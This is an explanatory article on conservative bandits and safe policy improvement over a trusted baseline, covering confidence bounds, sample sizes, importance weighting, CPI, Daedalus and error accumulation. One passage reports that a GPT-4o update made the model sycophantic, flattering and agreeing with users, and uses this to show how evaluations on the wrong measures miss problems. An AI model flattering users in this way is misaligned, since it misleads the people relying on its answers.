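# Conservative bandits and high-confidence policy improvement over a trusted baseline

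## The problem of replacing a policy that already works

Conservative bandits and high-confidence policy improvement are two groups of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. Both start from a system that already makes decisions reasonably well. A learning algorithm may change those decisions, but with high probability it must perform at least as well as the existing system, or fall short by no more than a set amount. The user chooses the required probability and any allowed shortfall beforehand.

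Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, use a fictional web company, Zonlex, to illustrate the problem. Zonlex earns a small sum whenever a visitor clicks on something on its landing page. Its best engineers have worked out over the years what to show there, and the page brings in a decent income, but the manager suspects that other content would bring in much more. To find out, Zonlex has to show that content to real visitors. Standard learning algorithms experiment most freely at the start, when they know least, but Zonlex cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point.

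Internet companies usually run an A/B test, which shows the new page to a small share of visitors and the old page to the rest. With a share of 10%, expected revenue would fall by only 10% even if the new page earned nothing. But if the two pages are close in value, the test may have to run for a very long time, and if the manager stops it early, the company may miss an improvement.

### Terms

A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing actions based on what the system can observe. Zonlex's policy might be to show a short page to visitors on phones and a long one to everyone else. The baseline policy is the one in use before learning begins.

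Many systems make several decisions in a row, so a single reward is a poor measure of how well they do. The return is the total reward over one episode, such as a visitor's session, often with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. A session with rewards of 1, 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. A policy's performance is its expected return.

The simplest learning problem of this kind is the bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, the learner picks one of several actions, or "arms", and sees only that arm's reward. Its choice does not affect which arms are available or what they pay in later rounds. For example, choosing which of two landing pages to show each visitor is a two-armed bandit problem if the visitors are unconnected.

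In a Markov decision process, by contrast, actions have later effects. A shop that sends a customer a coupon today changes what that customer will buy next week. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines a Markov decision process by a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. In the shop example, the customer's recent purchases are the state and sending the coupon is the action.

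Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with always playing the best available action or policy. If the best page earns 0.15 clicks per visit and the old one earns 0.10, 1,000 visits to the old page add 50 clicks of expected regret. If a company never replaces a baseline that is worse than the best option, its regret therefore grows in proportion to its traffic.

Logged data record what the system observed in each past episode, what it did and what reward followed. One line of Zonlex's log might record that a visitor was on a phone, that the system chose the short page with probability 0.8, and that the visitor clicked once. Storing the probability lets an analyst later reweight the log and estimate how a different policy would have done.

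A lower confidence bound is a number, computed from data, that lies below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where the error level δ is the permitted probability of failure. If 600 visits to a new page average 0.20 clicks and the margin for chance is 0.05, the bound is 0.15. The probability describes the procedure, so if it were repeated on many fresh datasets, at most a fraction δ of the bounds would exceed the true value.

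### The deployment rule

The rule is to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance and switch only if that bound exceeds the baseline's performance. If the new policy is no better than the baseline, the rule can deploy it only when the bound exceeds the policy's true performance, which happens with probability at most δ.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user choose a probability δ and a performance floor, which may be the baseline's performance. The algorithm returns either a policy whose lower bound on performance reaches the floor or "No Solution Found". Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. They add that calling a particular policy safe expresses a belief based on the data, since the policy may still be bad.

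Others bound the difference between the two policies. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, deploy a candidate only if the lower bound on its gain over the baseline is above zero. Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, calls a rule sound if its probability of deploying a policy no better than the baseline is at most δ in every environment that could have produced the log. The same approach applies to language models that use best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts N answers and a scoring function picks one, so that N = 1 is ordinary sampling. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) includes a selection rule that moves to a larger N only when the lower bound on the improvement is positive. Its guarantee of no harm is asymptotic, becoming exact only as the sample grows, whereas Thomas and colleagues also offer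 a bound that holds at any sample size.

The rule applies in two settings. In the offline setting, the learner must choose a policy using a fixed dataset. As Levine and colleagues describe it, training never touches the environment, and the policy runs only once training is over. No visitor suffers from the learner's mistakes during training, but the learner cannot collect data that it lacks, and this can rule out a switch altogether. Wang proves that if the new policy would take actions the old one never took, a sound rule can certify the new policy only if it would still beat the old policy when each of those actions received the worst possible reward. For example, if every visitor in the log saw the short page, the log can justify a switch to the long page only if the short page earns less than the worst the long page could earn.

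In the online setting, the learner chooses the actions itself and loses reward through its mistakes as it learns. Wu and colleagues require that after every round the total reward so far be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned. The allowed loss α is 0.1 for Zonlex, so a plan that falls 30% below the baseline in the first month breaks the constraint even if it recovers by December. Because there is no single moment of deployment, Wu and colleagues apply the lower bound in each round to a running budget of reward above the required minimum.

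### How much data the rule needs

A basic calculation shows the downside of the rule. It assumes that the new page and its number of trials, n, are fixed before any results are seen, that the trials are independent, with rewards between 0 and 1, and that the baseline's average reward is known. Wu and colleagues consider this last assumption reasonable when the default action has been in use for a long time.

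The tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded, independent quantities can stray from its expected value. In the one-sided form that appears in *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Known Reward Functions* (2016), the probability that the sum of the rewards exceeds its expectation by s or more is at most exp(−2s²/n). For the average, with s = nε, the probability of an excess of ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

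ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls this margin the confidence radius. The lower confidence bound is the observed average minus ε.

For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the radius falls to 0.05 when n is about 3 / (2 × 0.05²), or 600 trials. With that many trials, a policy whose true gain is exactly 0.05 passes only about half the time, because its observed average must exceed the baseline by more than the radius. The same inequality, applied to averages that come out too low, gives a 95% chance of passing once the radius is half the gain. That takes four times the data, or about 2,400 trials.

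Both numbers grow with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain five times smaller takes 25 times as many trials. The last column below shows how much traffic Zonlex would need if it sent a tenth of its visitors to the new page.

| True gain per trial | Trials to pass about half the time | Trials to pass with 95% probability | Total visits at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 600 | 6,000 |
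| 0.05 | 600 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 |

A stricter δ requires far fewer extra trials than a smaller gain does. Moving δ from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the permitted error to a fifth but raises the number of trials in the half-the-time column by only about 54%, because δ enters through a logarithm. An unknown baseline adds more trials than the stricter δ. If Zonlex also has to measure the old page on fresh visitors, it needs about 4,800 trials on each page, by Hoeffding's inequality, to detect a gain of 0.05 with the same assurance.

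Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the rewards, so its estimates are cautious. For rewards close to a fair coin flip, a normal approximation suggests that about 1,700 trials would already give the same test a 95% chance of passing. A tighter bound can reduce the number further, but it cannot remove the dependence on the inverse square of the gain. Wang proves that any sound rule needs on average at least ln(1/δ)/K* logged episodes, where K* measures how easily the real environment can be distinguished from the nearest one in which the new policy brings no gain. As the gain Δ shrinks, K* approaches Δ²/(2σ²), where σ² is a variance that depends on the problem, so the minimum number of episodes grows as 1/Δ². For larger gains this approximation can be badly off. On Wang's randomly generated test problems, the true K* ranged from 0.014 to 19.4 times the approximate value.

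### Two errors, one of them under control

Kohavi et al. (2012), writing about online experiments at companies such as Microsoft, warn that incorrect results may lead a company to deploy bad ideas or rule out good ones. A deployment rule can make the same two errors, by deploying a policy worse than the baseline or by keeping the baseline when the new policy is better. The error level δ limits only the probability of the first error, so a useless rule that never deploys a new policy satisfies every δ.

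With 600 trials and a true gain of 0.05, δ is 5% but the chance of keeping the worse page is about 50%. If that page then serves another million visits, Zonlex loses about 50,000 clicks. A failed deployment shows up in the accounts, but nobody sees the clicks a better page would have earned. This may be one reason guarantees so often cover only the error of deploying a worse page. Covering only that error makes sense when a bad deployment does lasting damage, but it is harder to defend when the company could reverse the change the next morning.

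In experiments on synthetic data, Sawarni and colleagues measure how often a method returns a policy worse than the baseline (the mistake rate) and how often it returns a strictly better one (the improvement rate). Their own method keeps the baseline's choice where several near-optimal policies disagree, uses the learned choice elsewhere, and then tests the combined policy. With δ at 0.05, its mistake rate stayed at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions. A simpler method, which picks the policy that scores highest on the training data and then tests it, did better with 500 observations or fewer. From 1,000 observations on, the method of Sawarni and colleagues improved on the baseline more often and by more. Methods with the same δ can thus differ a good deal in how often they return an improvement, or in how long they take. In Wang's comparison on Tiger, a small standard problem in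 which the learner cannot see the full state, the best of the older betting-based tests needed up to 4.1 times as many episodes as the new one.

### What a baseline guarantee assumes

The guarantee only compares the new policy with the baseline. If Zonlex's old page misleads its visitors, a new page that is "no worse" may mislead them just as much. The statistics can't establish that the baseline is acceptable, so the user has to judge that beforehand.

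The reward must also measure what matters. Kohavi et al. describe an experiment at Bing in which a bug caused very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, presumably because people who don't find an answer search again and click on ads. Bing used both measures to judge its progress. Given enough data, a deployment rule that used either one as its reward would have deployed the bug with high confidence, even if δ had been calculated correctly.

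Something similar happened with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that A/B tests seemed to indicate that the few users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later rolled it back. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule those testers. These checks were not a formal test with a stated δ, but such a test on the same measures would have missed the same problem.

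Finally, the future must resemble the data. Thomas and colleagues assume that how episodes begin and how states and rewards are generated stay the same over time, and they warn that their guarantees are only approximate otherwise. They mention that companies commonly retrain the policies that select advertisements every day because conditions shift. The sample sizes above are hard to collect before that happens. At 20,000 visits a day, collecting the 600,000 visits needed to confirm a gain of 0.01 takes a month, and customers' habits may have changed since the earliest visits.

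## 2002 to 2015: from small guaranteed steps to a test before deployment

One way to avoid damaging a policy that works is to change it only a little at a time. Conservative policy iteration (CPI), which Kakade and Langford introduced in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), does this and guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every change it makes is an improvement. In practice, this guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. The methods that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published in 2015 do not limit the size of the change, but they require the new policy to pass a test on logged data before deployment.

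### Conservative policy iteration

Ordinary policy iteration estimates the value of each action under the current policy, then switches to the action with the highest estimate in every state at once. With exact estimates, this never makes the policy worse. But if the estimated value of some state is off by e, the new policy can be worse by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9, that is 18 times the error.

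Kakade and Langford use the advantage of an action to see when a change helps. The advantage is the expected return from taking the action once and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. If a shop's current policy is worth 0.40 from some state, and sending a coupon there first would raise that to 0.43, the coupon's advantage is 0.03. All values are scaled to lie between 0 and R, the largest reward for a single decision.

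The performance difference lemma connects advantages to the performance J of any two policies, π and π′:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

Here A is the advantage measured against the current policy π, and E averages over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The equation is exact, but nobody has run π′ yet, so nobody knows which states it would visit. If the shop sends coupons to everyone, many customers will soon have full cupboards, and the log may contain few such customers.

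What the learner can estimate is the policy advantage Ā, which averages the advantages of the actions π′ would take over the states that the current policy visits. The two averages are close if the two policies visit similar states. As *Safe Policy Iteration*, a paper on a successor to CPI, explains, similar policies do visit similar states. CPI therefore mixes the two policies:

π_new = (1 − λ)π + λπ′.

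At each decision, the system follows π′ with probability λ and the current policy otherwise. The chance that it has not yet followed π′ by decision t is (1 − λ)^t. Until it does, it visits states exactly as often as the current policy would, so Ā measures the effect of the next action correctly. Harm that Ā misses requires at least two uses of π′, one to lead the system into unfamiliar states and another to choose badly there. For small λ, the expected gain therefore grows in proportion to λ, while the possible hidden loss grows only with λ². Kakade and Langford prove that

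J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ (λ/(1 − γ)) × [ Ā − 2λγM/(1 − γ(1 − λ)) ],

where M is the largest average advantage of π′ in any single state, ignoring its sign. If Ā is positive, a small enough λ makes the right-hand side positive too.

Since M is at most R, they simplify the bound and choose the step size that maximizes it, λ = (1 − γ)Ā/4R. The guaranteed gain is then Ā²/8R. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and Ā = 0.1, λ is 0.0025, so the new policy follows π′ in one decision out of 400. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. At twice this step size, the simplified bound is zero.

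The learner also has to estimate Ā from data. In each round, the full algorithm finds a candidate π′, estimates Ā to within h/3, where h is a chosen tolerance, and stops if the estimate is below 2h/3. Otherwise it takes a step, which raises performance by at least h²/72R. Performance can't exceed R, so the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/h² rounds, or 7,200 rounds for h = 0.1 and R = 1. With four actions and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding calculation in the proof requires about a million sampled episodes in each of those rounds.

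Thomas and colleagues found CPI impractical for protecting a baseline. They tested it on a 4 × 4 gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves one square at a time towards a goal. CPI had not changed the policy once by the end of their plot, at about 1,400 episodes, while their own methods had improved it well before then. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Thomas's doctoral thesis, calls this comparison unfair to CPI. Kakade and Langford gave the sample sizes only up to unspecified constants, because they wanted to show how the need for data grows with the size of the problem. CPI is also guaranteed to change any policy that is far enough from optimal, after a number of episodes known in advance. The 2015 methods have no such guarantee.

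Another obstacle for a company is that CPI must be able to start episodes in states drawn from a chosen distribution, which Kakade and Langford call a restart distribution. They recommend spreading these starting states widely so that the learner sees situations the current policy rarely reaches, but a shop can't restart its customers in arbitrary states. CPI also guarantees improvement only in performance measured from the restart distribution. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update can't always improve both this performance and performance from the real starting states, so a step that CPI counts as an improvement may make things worse for actual customers.

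Later work has kept the small steps more often than the guarantee. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of CPI or its successor yet keeps the guarantee at each step when a fitted function, such as a neural network, approximates the values.

### Estimating the return of a policy nobody has run

Testing a new policy before deployment requires a lower confidence bound on its performance, computed from episodes that the old policy generated. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) obtains this bound through importance weighting. For each decision in a logged episode, the method divides the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded action by the probability that the old policy took it. It multiplies these ratios together to get the episode's weight, then multiplies the weight by the episode's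 return to get the importance-weighted return.

Suppose an episode has three decisions, and the baseline took each recorded action with probability 0.5. If the new policy would have taken them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the weight is 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2, or about 0.65. A return of 0.6 then counts as 0.39. The analyst doesn't need to know how likely customers are to respond in a given way to each action, because those probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out.

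The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance if the old policy could have taken every action the new one would take. If the old policy could never take some of those actions, the estimate is too low on average, because Thomas and colleagues scale returns to between 0 and 1 and the missing episodes could only add to the total. A lower bound therefore stays valid, but the new policy may be unable to pass the test.

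The weights cause difficulty because they multiply across decisions. Suppose every decision has two actions, and the baseline takes each with probability 0.5 while the new policy takes one of them with probability 0.9. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the baseline's is then either 1.8 or 0.2 at each decision, and after T decisions the largest possible weight is 1.8^T. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight (the second moment) is the product of T factors of (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64, so it grows as 1.64^T. The last column below assumes that every return is exactly 1, so the weights are the only source of noise.

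| Decisions per episode (T) | Largest weight | Baseline's chance of producing it | Second moment | Episodes for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 1 in 32 | 11.9 | 4,300 |
| 10 | 357 | 1 in 1,024 | 141 | 56,000 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 19,810 | 7.9 million |

At T = 20, the new policy would take its preferred action all 20 times in about 12% of episodes. The baseline does so about once in a million episodes. A log of 100,000 episodes will probably contain no such episode, in which case the estimate leaves out that 12%. If the log does contain one, its weight of 127,000 dominates the estimate.

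Thomas and colleagues met the same problem on Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 20 decisions per episode, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest among 100,000 logged episodes was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the largest possible value, so the 95% lower bound on a quantity that cannot be negative was about −5.8 million.

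### Three lower bounds

To get a usable bound, Thomas and colleagues cut off the tail. They replace every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. This can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound for the truncated returns is also a lower bound for the originals. They then apply an inequality that uses the observed variance as well as the range:

lower bound = Ȳ − s × √( 2 ln(2/δ)/n ) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

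where Ȳ is the average of the n truncated returns and s is their standard deviation. A large c widens the margin in the last term, and a small c throws away too much of the return. The threshold must not depend on the data used in the bound, so the method chooses it on a twentieth of the episodes and computes the bound on the rest. In the Mountain Car example the best threshold was around 100, and the bound was 0.154. An older inequality that depends on the largest observed value, instead of the largest possible one, gave 0.055.

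The truncated bound assumes only that episodes are independent and the environment stays the same. It tends to be lower than necessary, so Thomas and colleagues also offer two approximate bounds in their paper on policy improvement.

One method uses Student's t-test, which takes the average weighted return and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error. This assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is false for any finite number of episodes but becomes reasonable with enough of them. When the weights are heavily skewed, this can take a very large number of episodes. The t-test then usually gives a bound that is too low, but this is not guaranteed.

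The other approximate bound uses a form of the statistical bootstrap known as BCa, for "bias-corrected and accelerated". It draws 2,000 new samples from the logged returns, with replacement, and averages each one. The lower bound comes from the low end of these averages, after corrections for bias and skew. BCa assumes that the logged sample matches the true distribution, which is also false, particularly if the log contains none of the rare episodes with huge weights. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm "semi-safe" when it uses either approximate bound. They defend the approximation by arguing that real environments drift, and that assuming a stable environment may be further from the truth than assuming a normal average. That is a fair reason to worry more about drift, but the errors from the two assumptions can still add up.

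They compared the three bounds on samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and counted how often a 95% lower bound exceeded the true mean. Sample sizes ranged from 20 to 2,000, with 100,000 trials. The truncated bound never exceeded the mean, though a 5% error rate was allowed. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% as they grew, while BCa's stayed around 5%. When Thomas repeated the simulation with a million trials for his thesis, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

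Thomas and colleagues chose this distribution because its tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns, but its standard deviation is only 0.7 times its mean. In the two-action example above, the standard deviation of the weights is about 12 times their mean at T = 10 and 141 times at T = 20. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how BCa behaves on long episodes.

### What the bound costs in practice

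Thomas and colleagues also tested the truncated bound on a marketing problem. They trained a simulator of visitors on data from a large company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each of 20 decisions the policy chose between two classes of advertisement, and a click earned a reward of 1. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one about 0.086. To show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, the method needed two million episodes from the old policy. Even then the lower bound was 0.077, which Thomas and colleagues thought might not justify switching. Another three million episodes raised it to 0.0803.

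Running the new policy directly would have taken far fewer visitors. If clicks are roughly independent and the old policy's performance is known, a normal approximation suggests that about 2,600 episodes would be enough for the new policy to pass half the time. Part of the gap arises because the truncated bound is conservative, but much of it arises because no real visitor sees the new policy before the test. On a site this busy, collecting the extra data takes only days. In robotics, the need for extra data can rule the method out because robots produce data slowly, as *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out.

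Better weights reduce the amount of data needed. A reward early in an episode cannot depend on later actions, so there is no need to multiply it by the ratios for those actions. In his thesis, Thomas used a method of this kind on a similar marketing task. With 100,000 episodes, the lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.00447, above the old policy's observed rate of 0.00432. The new policy's true rate in the simulator was about 0.00496.

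Thomas also recommends plotting the confidence that the new policy reaches each level of performance, so that a manager can see the risk of a large loss as well as the chance of a gain. He warns that the guarantees for different levels don't all hold at once with the stated confidence. If a manager picks the most attractive level after looking at the plot, the guarantee for that level no longer applies.

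### Searching for a policy that will pass

A learner that can bound one policy's performance still needs a way to choose which policy to test. If it tests two bad policies on the same data, each with error level δ, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ, and a search may involve thousands of policies.

The batch algorithm of Thomas and colleagues avoids this by splitting the log. It uses one fifth of the episodes to search for a single candidate and tests that candidate once on the remaining four fifths. The test gets most of the data because its margin has to be small.

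To find a candidate that is likely to pass the test, the algorithm uses the training data to predict the lower bound that each policy would get on the larger test set. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound. To estimate the return, it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which introduces some bias but makes the estimate less noisy. The bias does not affect the guarantee, which depends only on the test data. An ordinary learning algorithm could also supply the candidate, but it might choose a policy with a high estimated return whose weights vary so much that it is unlikely to pass.

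With few episodes, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training data and then fail the test. To prevent this, a second version of the algorithm considers only mixtures of the baseline and another policy, using the same formula as CPI. With λ = 0.5, an action that the baseline takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixture. The algorithm chooses λ by cross-validation. It divides the training data into up to 20 parts and, for each part, searches on the others and scores the result on the part left out.

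Mixing also reduces the variance of the weights. In the two-action example, λ = 0.25 lowers the new policy's preferred probability from 0.9 to 0.6. The second moment at T = 20 then falls from 19,810 to about 2.2, and a standard error of 0.05 takes about 480 episodes instead of 7.9 million. A quarter of the change may bring only about a quarter of the gain, which takes 16 times as much data to detect, but that is still only about 7,600 episodes. Long episodes therefore favour small steps, as in CPI, although the step size now comes from data instead of a worst-case formula.

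The last step compares the candidate's lower bound with the performance floor and returns either the candidate or "No Solution Found". Thomas and colleagues also run the algorithm repeatedly as new data arrive, a procedure they call Daedalus. This repetition raises the question of how errors accumulate over many tests.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns either a policy that meets the user's performance floor or no policy at all. It does not imply that a returned policy meets the floor with probability 1 − δ. In his thesis, Thomas describes a procedure that returns "No Solution Found" with probability 1 − δ and some policy otherwise. This procedure satisfies the guarantee no matter how bad those policies are. If the user sets a floor that no policy can reach, every returned policy falls below it.

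The difference matters most when good candidates are rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 separate searches with δ = 0.05. In 900 of them the candidate falls just short of the floor, and in 100 it is good enough to pass half the time. In the worst case, 45 bad policies and 50 good ones pass, so nearly half of the deployed policies are bad. Thomas later renamed his method from "high confidence policy improvement" to "safe policy improvement" because the old name suggested that an improvement was nearly certain.

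### Results on Mountain Car

Thomas and colleagues ran the batch algorithm on Mountain Car with logs of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 episodes. They set δ to 0.05, used an estimate of the initial policy's performance as the floor, and averaged the results over 100 trials.

BCa needed the fewest episodes to improve the policy and the truncated bound needed the most. The truncated bound never led to a change with 50 episodes but did with 900, so the only one of the three bounds without a false assumption was usable on a log of moderate size. It may need somewhat fewer than 900 episodes, since there was no test between 200 and 900. Thomas and colleagues report that cross-validation brought the number down to 400. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

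These numbers are far smaller than the two million episodes of the marketing problem. The initial policy in Mountain Car left much room for improvement, and the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. A product that engineers have tuned for years is more like the marketing problem. Thomas and colleagues list the amount of data the method needs as a main drawback, along with the heavy computation that the search requires.

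### Comparing with an uncertain baseline

The guarantee does not fully cover the way the experiments used it, because Thomas assumes that the floor is a fixed number. If the floor is an estimate of the baseline's performance, it can come out too low by chance, and a policy worse than the baseline can then pass.

The effect can be large. Suppose a candidate is slightly worse than the baseline, and an analyst estimates the two from separate data, each with standard error s. Under a normal approximation with δ = 0.05, the candidate passes if its average exceeds the baseline's by at least 1.645s. But the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.41s, so the candidate passes about 12% of the time instead of 5%. If the baseline's average comes from a quarter as much data, the candidate passes about 23% of the time.

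Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, present a planner for automated cars that accepts a new driving policy if the BCa lower bound on its performance is at least as high as the estimated performance of the current policy. They call the result "monotonic performance enhancement", but the rule does not ensure this, because it ignores the uncertainty in the current policy's performance and BCa is itself approximate.

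A cautious remedy is to compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the baseline, each with error level δ/2, and require the lower bound to exceed the upper one. This is valid but uses more data than necessary. In the example with equal standard errors, the averages must now differ by 3.92s. A single bound on the difference requires only 2.33s, so the candidate needs about a third as much data to pass half the time.

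Bounding the difference directly helps even more if both estimates come from the same log, because much of the noise then cancels. Sawarni and colleagues do this for single-step decisions between two treatments. A person whom the candidate and the baseline would treat the same way contributes zero to the estimated difference. Otherwise, the person's outcome is divided by the probability of the treatment they received, then added if that was the candidate's treatment and subtracted if it was the baseline's. If the two policies disagree about a tenth of the people, only that tenth adds noise.

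This is where abstention comes in. A learner that overrides the baseline only where the evidence is good loses little of the gain and removes much of the noise from the test. The method of Sawarni and colleagues works as follows:

1. It sets aside test data and divides the remaining data in two. On one half, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value and collects all the others that score nearly as well.
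2. It pairs each of these near-optimal policies with the top one. A pair gives a policy that abstains wherever the two disagree.
3. On the other half of the training data, it picks the best abstaining policy. For each abstention, it credits the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p.
4. It replaces every abstention with the baseline's choice and computes a lower bound on the gain over the baseline, using the test data. If the bound is above zero, it returns the policy.

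A larger bonus makes the learner abstain more often, which makes the test easier to pass but leaves less to gain. The right bonus is unknown, so the method tries bonuses from smallest to largest and returns the first policy that passes. Several tests on the same data would inflate the error, so the method gives each of k tests an error level of δ/k. With the five bonuses in the experiments, from 0 to 0.20, each test has an error level of 1%, and the margin grows from 1.645 to 2.33 standard errors.

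Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with a positive bonus, the abstaining policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without a bonus, it shrinks only as 1/√n. The faster rate counts the bonus as real reward, so it does not establish a way around the slow learning that a baseline guarantee imposes. Once the baseline's choices replace the abstentions, a company earns whatever the baseline earns in those cases. The lower bound in the final test uses a normal approximation, so the 5% error level is approximate for finite samples.

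The experiments used simulated people with five random characteristics, two of which determined whether a treatment helped or harmed them. Sample sizes ranged from 200 to 5,000, and the amount of noise and the quality of the baseline also varied. The comparison included two versions of the 2015 method, one using a truncated bound and the other the t-test. With 1,000 or more observations, abstention improved on the baseline more often than either version, and by a larger average amount.

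Bounding the difference also helps, so abstention may not account for all of this advantage over the 2015 method. Comparing abstention with simply testing the highest-scoring policy is a fairer measure of what abstention adds, because both methods bound the difference. Abstention did better than that method only on the larger samples, possibly because it has to divide its training data and spread δ over five tests.

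The experiments do not cover episodes with many decisions, where weighting is hardest, but the same subtraction is possible there. If the baseline generated the log, an episode with return G and weight w contributes G(w − 1) to the estimated difference. This is zero whenever the two policies give every recorded action the same probability. If the new policy from the earlier example departs from the baseline at only 3 of the 20 decisions in each episode, the largest weight falls from 127,000 to 5.8 and the second moment from 19,810 to 4.4. Limiting the number of departures can therefore help the test as much as making each departure small. Baseline bootstrapping, a later method, limits departures state by state.

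## 2015 to 2026: repeating the test over many deployments

A company that has replaced its baseline once will usually want to improve the new policy too. Thomas and colleagues turned their batch test into an incremental algorithm called Daedalus to do this. Repeating the test lets the learner collect data from better and better policies, but each round adds another chance of error, and later rounds usually need far more data than earlier ones.

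### The Daedalus loop

Daedalus keeps a list of certified policies, which at first contains only the initial policy. It then repeats four steps:

1. It runs the policy on the list with the highest estimated return for a fixed number of episodes.
2. It adds a fifth of the new episodes to the training data and the rest to the test data.
3. It searches the training data for a candidate and tests that candidate against the performance floor, as in the batch algorithm.
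4. If the candidate passes and has a higher estimated return than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and discards the test data.

If the candidate fails, the algorithm keeps the test data and adds to them from the next batch. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a variant, Daedalus2, which never discards test data. They used the same δ and floor as in the batch experiments, so the floor did not rise as the policy improved. With BCa, the approximate bound that needed the least data in the batch experiments, Daedalus2 improved the policy after as few as 50 episodes.

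The loop also achieved higher returns from the same number of episodes. With 200 episodes on Mountain Car and either approximate bound, the batch algorithm reached a return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Episodes from a good policy resemble those from even better policies, so the importance weights vary less and the lower bounds are tighter.

Daedalus2 never certified a policy below the floor on the gridworld or the marketing problem, although the marketing result comes from only ten trials. On Mountain Car its error rate was below 0.6%, against an allowed 5%. The fixed floor is probably one reason, because once the return has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, most candidates lie well above a floor of 0.2 and few errors are possible. But a candidate with a return of 0.5 would also meet the floor, and only the estimates in step 4 would keep it from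 replacing the better policy. The user can raise the floor after each round, which makes the next test harder to pass.

Daedalus2 loses its strict guarantee because it keeps the test data. Suppose the first test set happens to contain several episodes in which coupons worked unusually well. A policy that sends many coupons is then more likely to pass the test. Once deployed, that policy generates new training data, which may lead the search to pick a similar candidate, and the same episodes help that candidate pass. Because the test data influenced the choice of candidate, the importance-weighted returns may no longer be unbiased estimates of its performance.

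This problem does not arise before the first policy change, because the initial policy generates every episode until then. Thomas and colleagues expect the bias after that change to be small, and they still recommend Daedalus2 because its tests use a growing dataset. They argue that the conservatism of the truncated bound should far outweigh the error from reusing data. The low error rates are consistent with this argument, but they do not restore the guarantee.

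### How errors add up

The 2015 paper gave 2δ as an upper bound on the probability of certifying at least one policy below the floor in k rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* after a reader, Dohyun P. Kim, noticed the mistake. The corrected bound follows from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

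With δ = 0.05, the bound for ten rounds is 50% instead of 10%. From 20 rounds on, the bound is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If the rounds were independent, the probability of at least one error in ten rounds would be at most 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Thomas left open whether this smaller bound holds for Daedalus, whose rounds share training data.

The usual fix is to divide the permitted error among the rounds. If the total is δ = 5% and round k uses an error level of δ/2^k, the levels are 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 5%. By the Hoeffding calculation, the amount of data needed to detect a given gain about half the time is proportional to the natural logarithm of one over the error level. That logarithm is 3.0 for a single test at 5% and 9.9 for round 10, where the level is about 0.005%, so round 10 needs about 3.3 times as much data as the single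 test.

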